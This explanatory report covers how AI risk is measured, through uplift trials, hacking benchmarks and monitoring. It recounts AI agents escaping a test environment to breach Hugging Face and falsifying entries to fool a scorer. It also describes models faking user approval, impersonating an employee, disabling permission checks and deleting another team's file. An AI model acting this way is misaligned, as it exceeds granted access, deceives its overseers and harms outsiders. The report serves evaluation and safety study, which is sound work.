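A trial of medical advice is useful here because the task needs no manual skill. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave each of them written descriptions of an illness, such as one that begins with a persistent headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be relevant and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers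 randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without AI. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the group without AI.

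A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers studied closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

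When a model suggested a relevant condition, around half of users, and perhaps more, still did not include one in their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third were correct. Users had to pick from these suggestions, and their final lists were barely more accurate than the full set.

The usual tests did not predict this. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% while their users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated users identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios that were hard for them differed from those that were hard for real people. An evaluator who used simulated users instead of a slow trial would have misjudged both the size of the problem and which scenarios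 caused it.

The parallel with weapons is loose. The models date from 2024, and the participants earned £2.25 for responding to a hypothetical illness. Someone planning an attack would have months to learn how to question a model and a strong reason to check its answers. Still, the trial shows that users can fail to get information a model has, even when they only have to type.

### How much the null result rules out

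The laboratory trial's main outcome had a floor effect because only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Outside forecasters were more pessimistic but still expected more successes than there were. With so few finishers, one or two lucky participants could change which group came out ahead.

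The researchers calculated how likely the trial was to detect an effect when so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the share of finishers from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the share to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. So the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds, which many biosecurity experts would consider important.

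The trial is still fairly good evidence that the large advantage seen on screen did not carry over to the laboratory in mid-2025. The share of finishers in the AI group was 0.79 times that in the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a 3.5-fold gain like the one on screen. The interval is too wide to tell us much about whether a smaller advantage carried over.

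A task can also be too easy. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic (2025) describes its own small laboratory study, which found no evidence of uplift. All participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so AI had little room to help.

The Los Alamos pilot fell between these extremes but was tiny. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper gives a final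 total of three for the internet-only group, but the successes it reports for the two attempts add up to two. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference AI would make for people working alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. The later trial shows the danger in this advice, since nearly everyone with AI may fail such a task too. Their more robust suggestion is to split the work into stages and let people attempt each stage even if they failed the one before, so that a single difficult step doesn't hide how they do on the rest.

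The age of the models also limits what the laboratory trial can show. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and participants had two of the newest for only the last weeks. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". The trial's null result cannot contradict that claim, because no participant had a model nearly as capable.

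Some of the trial's conditions were harder than those of a real attack, and others were easier. Participants couldn't ask other people for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks. But they didn't have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. These conditions affect how many people finish, with or without AI. Their effect on the difference AI makes is less clear, and METR's post on the lessons of the trial leaves open whether such studies overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

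Some critics think that these trials underestimate the risk. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which argues that people have exaggerated the importance of hands-on skill, and which found that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. This is a serious finding about what the models know, but the Virology Capabilities Test already seemed to show that they could give accurate guidance, and the medical trial shows how much can go wrong when people get guidance from a model.

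### Novices or experts

Another criticism is that these trials study novices rather than people with training. Trained people ask better questions, notice wrong answers and can already do much of the manual work, so a better model should help them first. By the time novices succeed in a trial, experts may have been benefiting for years. Past attackers had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably behind the anthrax letters of 2001.

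The earlier two-ability example supports this criticism, since the same gain in knowledge was worth about ten times as much when execution was good. Chan and colleagues expect a more complicated pattern. They suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth because they already have the skills.

The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose a country has 300 million people, of whom 200,000 have a doctorate in biology, and one person in a million in either group wants to kill on a large scale. That makes about 300 dangerous novices and 0.2 dangerous experts. The experts would be the greater threat only if each was more than about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

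Even a ratio that large is easy to reach if a novice's chance of success is close to zero. If an expert with AI would succeed one time in ten, a novice's chance would have to be at least one in 15,000 for novices to matter more. The underlying disagreement between the two sides is whether a novice's chance is above or below that threshold, and a trial with 153 people can't measure a chance that small. It can only test whether novices manage some of the easier parts. The wish to kill may also not be equally common in both groups, and experts and novices may not attempt equally deadly attacks.

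Numbers also don't determine when to act. Someone who thinks novices are the larger danger still has a reason to test experts, because a gain among experts would give earlier warning.

### Trials of written plans

So far, researchers have tested experts mainly by asking them to write plans. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, includes one uplift trial on a virology protocol and another on creative biology. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a virology trial and a trial on catastrophic scenarios, and Anthropic lists both among its tests of biological risk. Biologists with PhD-level training who used a model averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a statistically significant difference.

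According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk evaluations, participants using Mythos Preview in the virology trial made 4.3 critical errors on average, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In the trial on catastrophic scenarios, no plan both benefited greatly from the model's help and seemed likely to succeed.

Participants made 6.6 critical errors with Opus 4.6 but only 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. The groups were probably too small and varied for a difference of one error to mean much, though the newer model may have been less useful for this task. Small, varied groups would also make the drop to 4.3 with Mythos Preview less certain. Mythos Preview also scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the Virology Capabilities Test (57.4% compared with 48.3%), so the two measures at least moved in the same direction.

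It is hard to say how much four critical errors in a plan reduce the risk. A novice who followed the plan would probably fail without knowing why, but an expert might notice the errors at the bench and correct them with the model's help. A trial that ends when the participant hands in a document cannot measure whether an expert would do this.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a similar trial with novices. The company makes models that anyone can download, and it wanted to know whether its new model, Beam, would add to the danger from models already available. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. An expert graded the plans on 14 points.

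Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support this conclusion, because it had no group without AI. The low scores do suggest that neither model makes it easy for a beginner to write a good plan in five hours. But the score of 56 is a reason for caution, because an attack needs only one capable user.

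Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test would not have predicted these results. Beam got 52% of its text-only questions right and Kimi K3 got 50.5%, both more than twice the experts' 21.1%. Refusals may account for some of the zeros. In a separate test, Beam refused 63% of requests related to catastrophic biological harm, more than most open models did. If it also refused some of the participants' requests, their scores would partly measure its safeguards. Users of a downloadable model can remove those safeguards with further training.

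### Experts in the laboratory

No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists in a physical laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe a demonstration in which junior researchers edited genes with the help of an AI system, but without a comparison, it doesn't show how they would have done without the AI. In another demonstration they describe, a robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions from OpenAI's o4-mini. If such robots became common, a lack of manual skill would hold back fewer people, and results from novices working by hand would become a poorer guide to the risk.

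The need for expert trials has grown as developers' concerns have shifted to expert-level work. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of how Anthropic judged that model's chemical and biological risks, notes that the company already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The company's remaining question is whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The critique urges Anthropic to run more tests with people and bring in outside assessors.

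Such trials are hard to run. According to METR's post, experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and work that could be misused needs closer supervision. Money is not the main obstacle, since the trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated cost of one well-known biology benchmark.

Experts also differ far more than beginners do. A researcher three years past a doctorate and the head of a virology laboratory would both count as experts, and in a small trial, chance could easily put most of the stronger experts in one group. One proposed solution is for each expert to do two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. The trial then needs fewer people because it compares each expert's performance with AI to their own performance without it. Finding two equally hard tasks is difficult, because the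 researchers would first have to test both on experts working without AI.

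## Cybersecurity tests, rebuilt tests and real incidents

Cybersecurity tests can come closer to real harm than the biology trials do, because a test can use the same software that attackers target, and a computer can check whether the attack worked. Since July 2026, researchers have also been able to compare test scores with what AI agents did to a real company.

### Four kinds of hacking test

An attacker has to choose a target, find a weakness in it and build an exploit for it. They then usually have to move from the first machine to more important ones, avoid the network's defenders, and keep access long enough to do damage. No common test covers all of this. The table shows what typical tests require, with the least realistic kind on the left.

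| Part of a real attack | Set puzzles | Known flaws | Simulated networks | Unknown flaws in real software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | No | No | No | No |
| Finding a weakness | Yes, a planted one | Rarely | Yes, a planted one | Yes |
| Building a working attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving between machines | Rarely | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Avoiding defenders | Rarely | No | Rarely | No |
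| Keeping access for days | No | No | Rarely | No |

Set puzzles are mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to retrieve a piece of text, the flag, that testers have hidden behind a weakness. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Unlike an attacker who picks a real company, someone solving a puzzle knows that a weakness exists and that a person could find it in a reasonable time. Puzzles also usually have no defenders, so a clumsy attempt carries no penalty.

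In tests of the second kind, the model receives a real, published flaw and must turn it into a working attack. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, built one from 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They criticise earlier benchmarks for counting a crash as success, since crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. Some earlier testers also switched off defences that a real attacker would face. Lee and Brumley leave the defences on and divide the work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. But they also give the model the fix for the flaw, which shows where the flaw is. This is realistic for attackers who wait for a fix to be released and then attack people who have not installed it.

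Simulated networks, also called cyber ranges, test whether a model can link the many steps of an attack. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a break-in at a company and takes 32 steps. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts in spring 2026. The only model to complete it before then was Mythos Preview. No model had then completed Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system.

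The most realistic tests require the model to find unknown flaws in real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real systems. A model can't solve these from memory if the flaw is new. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests whether agents can find documented flaws in large programs, but its runs also turned up three new ones, which earned a $20,000 reward from Google. Even these tests leave out delivering the attack to a victim and staying undetected afterwards.

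### How quickly the older tests saturated

Constantin's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (2026) reported a warning in Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* that tests meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months." David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks and that by late 2025 his team considered those benchmarks useless. Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so Slater has a reason to say this, but OpenAI acted on the same view. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, a test of known flaws in web applications, because both are saturated. OpenAI had used them to decide whether a model reached the High level, one below Critical.

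ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley published in May 2026, was meant to be much harder. Of the eight publicly available models they tested, only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws, and it did so once, using OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did it for 18 of the 41. By 1 September, less than four months after publication, Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tested.

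Some evaluators still considered benchmarks useful. OpenAI replaced the retired tests with harder ones, including one built on security flaws too recent to be in the model's training data, and relied more on experts who watched the model attack real software.

### What a drop from 100% to 39% means

OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of ExploitBench's flaws in its training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100.0% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, which covers June to August 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

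There is some evidence that memory helped Astra on the original benchmark. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been assigned, then recalled a different published flaw and got in through that one. OpenAI writes that the original scores "may be artificially inflated" for this reason. But the difference of 61 points isn't a measure of how much of Astra's score came from memory, because the two tests differ in at least three other ways.

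The two tests were scored differently. On the original, Astra had five attempts at each flaw, and one full success earned full credit. If all five fell short, it earned partial credit for the steps it had completed. OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of running code successfully. If one success in several attempts had been enough for each of the 20 flaws, the score would be a multiple of 5%, so 39.0% suggests an average over repeated attempts.

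Under the original rules, full successes alone could have given Astra a score anywhere from 39% to about 92% on the new test, depending on how its successes were spread across the flaws. If Astra had a 39% chance of success at every attempt on every flaw, and the attempts were independent, its chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.61⁵, or about 92%. If it instead always succeeded on 39% of the flaws and never on the rest, extra attempts would not help, and the score would stay at 39%.

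The targets also differ, since the original benchmark uses V8 on its own and the newer version includes official releases of Chrome. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code, as OpenAI points out in a footnote, so even a perfect attacker might score well below 100%.

The gap therefore shows that a score of 100% on old flaws does not reliably predict how often Astra can exploit new ones. It does not show how much of the original score came from memory. It also does not show that Astra is less dangerous than that score suggested, because memorised attacks can also do harm.

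The new version is more useful for comparing models. OpenAI says that a limit on the number of turns held Sol to 5.5%, and that Sol reached 11.5% with fewer limits. Astra's 39% is still more than three times as high. During the test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. Those discoveries probably matter more for judging risk than the 39%, and they could not be inferred from the score.

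Low scores also need careful interpretation. Astra solved 42.4% of the tasks in ExploitGym, another test of known flaws. In OpenAI's runs of an earlier version, 198 of the 898 tasks were never solved by any model. If many of those are impossible, part of the benchmark's difficulty has nothing to do with hacking skill, and Astra may have less room to improve than its score suggests.

### Did the tests warn early or late?

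People had good reason to distrust the puzzle tests. If the hard part of a real attack is choosing a target, avoiding defenders or keeping access, a model could solve every puzzle and still be of little use to a criminal, as in the earlier example with two abilities.

Yet in September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only the goal.

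The puzzles gave early warning in one sense, because models saturated them months before February 2026, when OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. But once models scored nearly full marks, nobody could tell from the puzzles whether the next threshold was a month or several years away. ExploitBench gave a better idea of the timing. In May, its results already showed one unreleased model doing work that public models could hardly begin.

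Benchmarks also contributed to the first formal warning. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, citing its internal evaluations and expert assessments. Trials on real software seem to have settled the question. In these trials, experts could supervise Astra and check its results but could not give it ideas. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents.

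OpenAI reports that Astra needed 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser and run commands on the computer running it. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

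Irregular's results are less one-sided. Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and a cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of testers may have defined "hardened" differently or given the model different amounts of time and help. OpenAI's public account describes only two of its own targets and names neither, so outsiders can't easily check whether Astra can successfully attack "many" hardened systems. It was still reasonable to decide before the evidence was complete, because the threshold is meant to trigger safeguards.

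Irregular also tested evasion, one of the skills most puzzles leave out. On its short challenges, Astra succeeded every time at finding and exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evasion. The critics had therefore identified a real weakness, but it was not enough to make the model safe.

OpenAI's judgement on Astra was a late warning. Seven weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had found previously unknown flaws in real software and used them to attack a company, without anyone directing them.

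### The Hugging Face incident

The attack began as an attempt to do well on the ExploitGym benchmark. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a service inside the test environment on 8 July and reached the public internet. They found login details, already exposed online, for users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these details and other weaknesses to break into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face. They read some private data and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident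 on 16 July. OpenAI linked the incident to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The first signs had come in May, when agents began leaving one another messages on the same internal service. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the service, and it shut the service down. It restarted its hacking tests two days later.

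OpenAI also let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, investigate for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra took no part. The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. They warn that Sol's analysis may have made the agents look better than they were.

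Accounts of why the agents broke in differ slightly. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, described the break-in soon afterwards as an attempt to steal the answers, and OpenAI also reported that the agents were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many already believed their own tasks had no solution.

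ExploitGym measures whether an agent can build a working attack. Suppose one agent with an impossible task reports that it can't be done, and another joins an attack on a company but never gets the scorer to accept its answer. Both count as failures, so the benchmark score doesn't distinguish between them, although that difference was the only thing that mattered to Hugging Face. An agent could have stayed within bounds by stopping, which takes no hacking skill.

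### Bad test environments or a dangerous tendency

One reading is that OpenAI built a bad test. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, a shared service with unknown flaws and days to look for a workaround. It also ran them without the instructions and checks that customers get. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that restoring its usual instructions and agent software could make attacks on surrounding systems more than 100 times rarer.

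Other testers made similar mistakes. In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. In some runs, an error in the instructions had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without breaking the rules. OpenAI (2026) describes another case, at Irregular, where the name of a made-up target happened to match a real website. Testers had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and it attacked the real site.

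The Irregular case looks mostly like a bad test, since the model seems to have thought that the site was part of the exercise. The Hugging Face case is harder to explain this way. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly told agents to use one specified flaw and nothing else. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical, and more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in anyway. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries, apparently made to test a way to deceive the scorer.

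OpenAI's review of the research model's training also suggests that the model tended to probe systems outside its task before the test. Agents did this more and more often during one training run, and in some cases training had rewarded them for it. AISI says that impossible tasks do not fully explain what it saw, because some agents behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The day before OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach, it had described a separate incident in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

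Two later experiments help to separate the explanations. In one, OpenAI tested different models in the same environment, using the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planting decoy systems nearby that a model could attack instead. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol attacked the decoys in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although it solved only 1.3% of the tasks. If impossible tasks and weak barriers were enough to cause the behaviour, Astra should have attacked some decoys too.

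The other experiment kept the model the same and changed the instructions. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went beyond its task in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by creating fake identities to get malicious code into a simulated public project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went beyond its task in 2 of 500 runs, about 30 times less often.

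Both readings are partly right. How often an agent breaks out of its task depends heavily on the environment and the instructions, but models also differ in how they respond to the same opportunity. Fixing the tests is worthwhile, but it would not remove that difference. In real use, agents will also encounter broken tools and impossible tasks, and users will not always remember to forbid everything they would object to.

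Astra's results also differed between the two experiments. It committed no violations in the decoy test, but it did in 12% of runs with AISI's first set of instructions. A developer who saw only the decoy test would conclude that the model stays within bounds, though OpenAI warns that the result is limited evidence about other tasks. In the decoy test, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was impossible on purpose, so it may have behaved well partly because it suspected a trap.

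The same uncertainty could make AISI's result look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they are not real, the 12% is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the open internet. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents other models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. In the runs AISI examined most closely, Astra always considered what it was allowed to do. It often asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

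## Consequential failures on tasks that look easy

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have avoided the harm by stopping. Other harmful mistakes are as easy to avoid, such as deleting a file that a colleague still needs or claiming a permission that nobody gave. Most models avoid them nearly every time, and hard benchmarks leave them out. Whether that omission matters depends on how often models still make these mistakes and what happens when they do.

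### Simple questions that models get wrong

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for tasks easy enough that models never fail them. They gave models of many sizes tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography questions, ranging from very easy to very hard. Models did better on items that people find easy, but even the largest models were not fully reliable on any range of easy items. The newer models were less likely to avoid a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

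Most of the last few errors on an easy test may be due to mistakes in the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using samples from 15 older benchmarks, most of them tests of arithmetic, logic and reading. They gave every question to several models and inspected by hand each one that any model got wrong. Then they corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous or made no sense, such as an arithmetic problem that began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty.

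Researchers who checked 15 benchmarks found that, on most of them, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, they removed 26 and corrected the answer to another. The other failures were real, and on most of the cleaned "platinum" benchmarks, none of the leading models of early 2025 answered every question correctly. In one question, stirring coffee with a pen is a bad idea "because it got full of ink," and most models said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Several models also erred consistently when asked which of two events happened second, naming the first event more than 85% of the time.

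Vendrow and colleagues blame benchmark saturation for models' continued failures on easy tasks. Once scores level off at around 90–95%, people attribute the remaining errors to bad questions and move on, so developers have little reason to fix the last real mistakes their models make.

Making a question easier can make models do worse. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they plainly can, because each purple one can meet a yellow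 one and both turn maroon.

Models did well on the original puzzles and poorly on the easy versions, where they often repeated steps from the original solutions. The researchers then rewrote some of the easy versions with the same logic in a new setting, such as football fans who change teams. Every model did better on these, so the familiar wording was at least part of the problem.

The same study includes tasks that are tedious rather than difficult, such as counting how often six given words appear in a paragraph. Given five attempts at each problem with a longer paragraph, GPT-4o got all six counts right at least once on only 30% of them. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 95%. But o1 dropped below 40% on much longer texts, even with only three words to count. Malek and colleagues attribute this partly to small errors that add up over many steps.

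The gap was much larger on image tasks, and the models tested were newer. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., July 2026) includes 17 tasks that people do by looking back and forth over a picture, such as following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 items. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine items right (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, but they often failed to notice when a program had misread the picture.

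These scores show that a model can rank near the top in reasoning and coding and still fail at something that nearly anyone can do. They do not measure how often models misread ordinary pictures, because the researchers deliberately used shapes and positions that no short description can capture.

Most of the models in these studies are no longer the leading ones. A current model would probably get the coffee question right, though it may have seen the question in its training data. The visual results are more recent, but they predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and ExploitBench shows how much a score can change in four months. So none of these numbers is a good estimate of how reliable the best models are now. Reliability is still hard to establish, because a model can get a perfect score on a test and still fail a good many times in use.

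### What a test without failures can rule out

Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 10,000 actions. If testers watch 1,000 actions, the chance that they see nothing wrong is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%. If customers then use the agent for 10 million actions a day, it will do about 1,000 harmful things a day.

The rule of three gives a quick upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who sees no failures in n runs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

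| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The 15 platinum benchmarks contain 3,000 questions in total. A model that answered all of them correctly could still get one in 1,000 similar questions wrong.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and either assumption can fail. Anthropic tested whether instructions hidden in web pages could hijack Fable 5.1 while it used a browser. With the company's strongest safeguards on, no attack worked in 110 scenarios, each attempted ten times. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the rule would put the success rate below about 0.3%. But attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the test would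 amount to 110 runs, and the upper limit would be about 2.7%.

Attackers also choose where to attack. In a coding test, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 or the older model that takes over some of its requests. Only 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the scenarios. A low success rate per attempt is weak evidence of safety if someone can keep trying until an attack works. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually get fewer attempts, because repeated failures make them easier to detect.

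An average score doesn't show how serious an agent's failures are. Two agents might each complete 99.9% of their tasks. One makes small formatting mistakes at random. The other fails only when a disk is full, which happens in one task out of 1,000, and then it deletes the backups to free up space. The benchmark gives both agents the same score. To tell them apart, a tester would have to read the failures one by one or run many tasks in which the disk is full.

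### Rare events in ordinary use

Developers can learn about rarer failures by monitoring a model in real use, which provides far more runs than any test. Anthropic monitors its employees' use of its models, and its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives examples of the rare workarounds mentioned earlier.

In one case, an employee told Fable 5.1 to post a code review. A helper agent refused because the request had not come directly from a person. Fable 5.1 then started a new helper and told it, in the employee's name, that the employee had written the review and wanted it posted without further questions. The employee had typed only the word "post". In another case, the model needed a person's approval to delete some computing jobs, so it made up a quotation in which the user approved.

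Such events occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. Other behaviour was rarer still, at under 0.001%. Fable 5.1 sometimes tried to launch other agents with permission checks turned off. Once, when it was supposed to count alerts that no human had answered, it reset the count after inventing a user who congratulated it. The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance on tests and no long-term plans to deceive.

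None of these actions was technically difficult to avoid. The model only had to ask the employee, or leave the count alone.

A failure rate per response can also look more reassuring than it should, because an agent may produce hundreds of responses during one task. A customer who wants to know how often tasks go wrong needs the rate per task. If one response in 10,000 goes wrong and a task takes 200 responses, about 2% of tasks will be affected. The true figure for Fable 5.1 could be much lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and failures may cluster in a few tasks.

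Monitoring finds only what the monitor recognises. During outside testing, Fable 5.1 read files outside its permitted area once in thousands of trials. The testers then reviewed their records and found that the older Fable 5 had done the same on the same test. Anthropic rates the incident as minor, partly because the model did not try to hide what it did. The company also concedes that some behaviour is too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of test sessions, and calls this an inherent limit of behavioural tests.

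### Cheating on everyday tasks

Testers can find some failures faster by creating the situations that provoke them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this with a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

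| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

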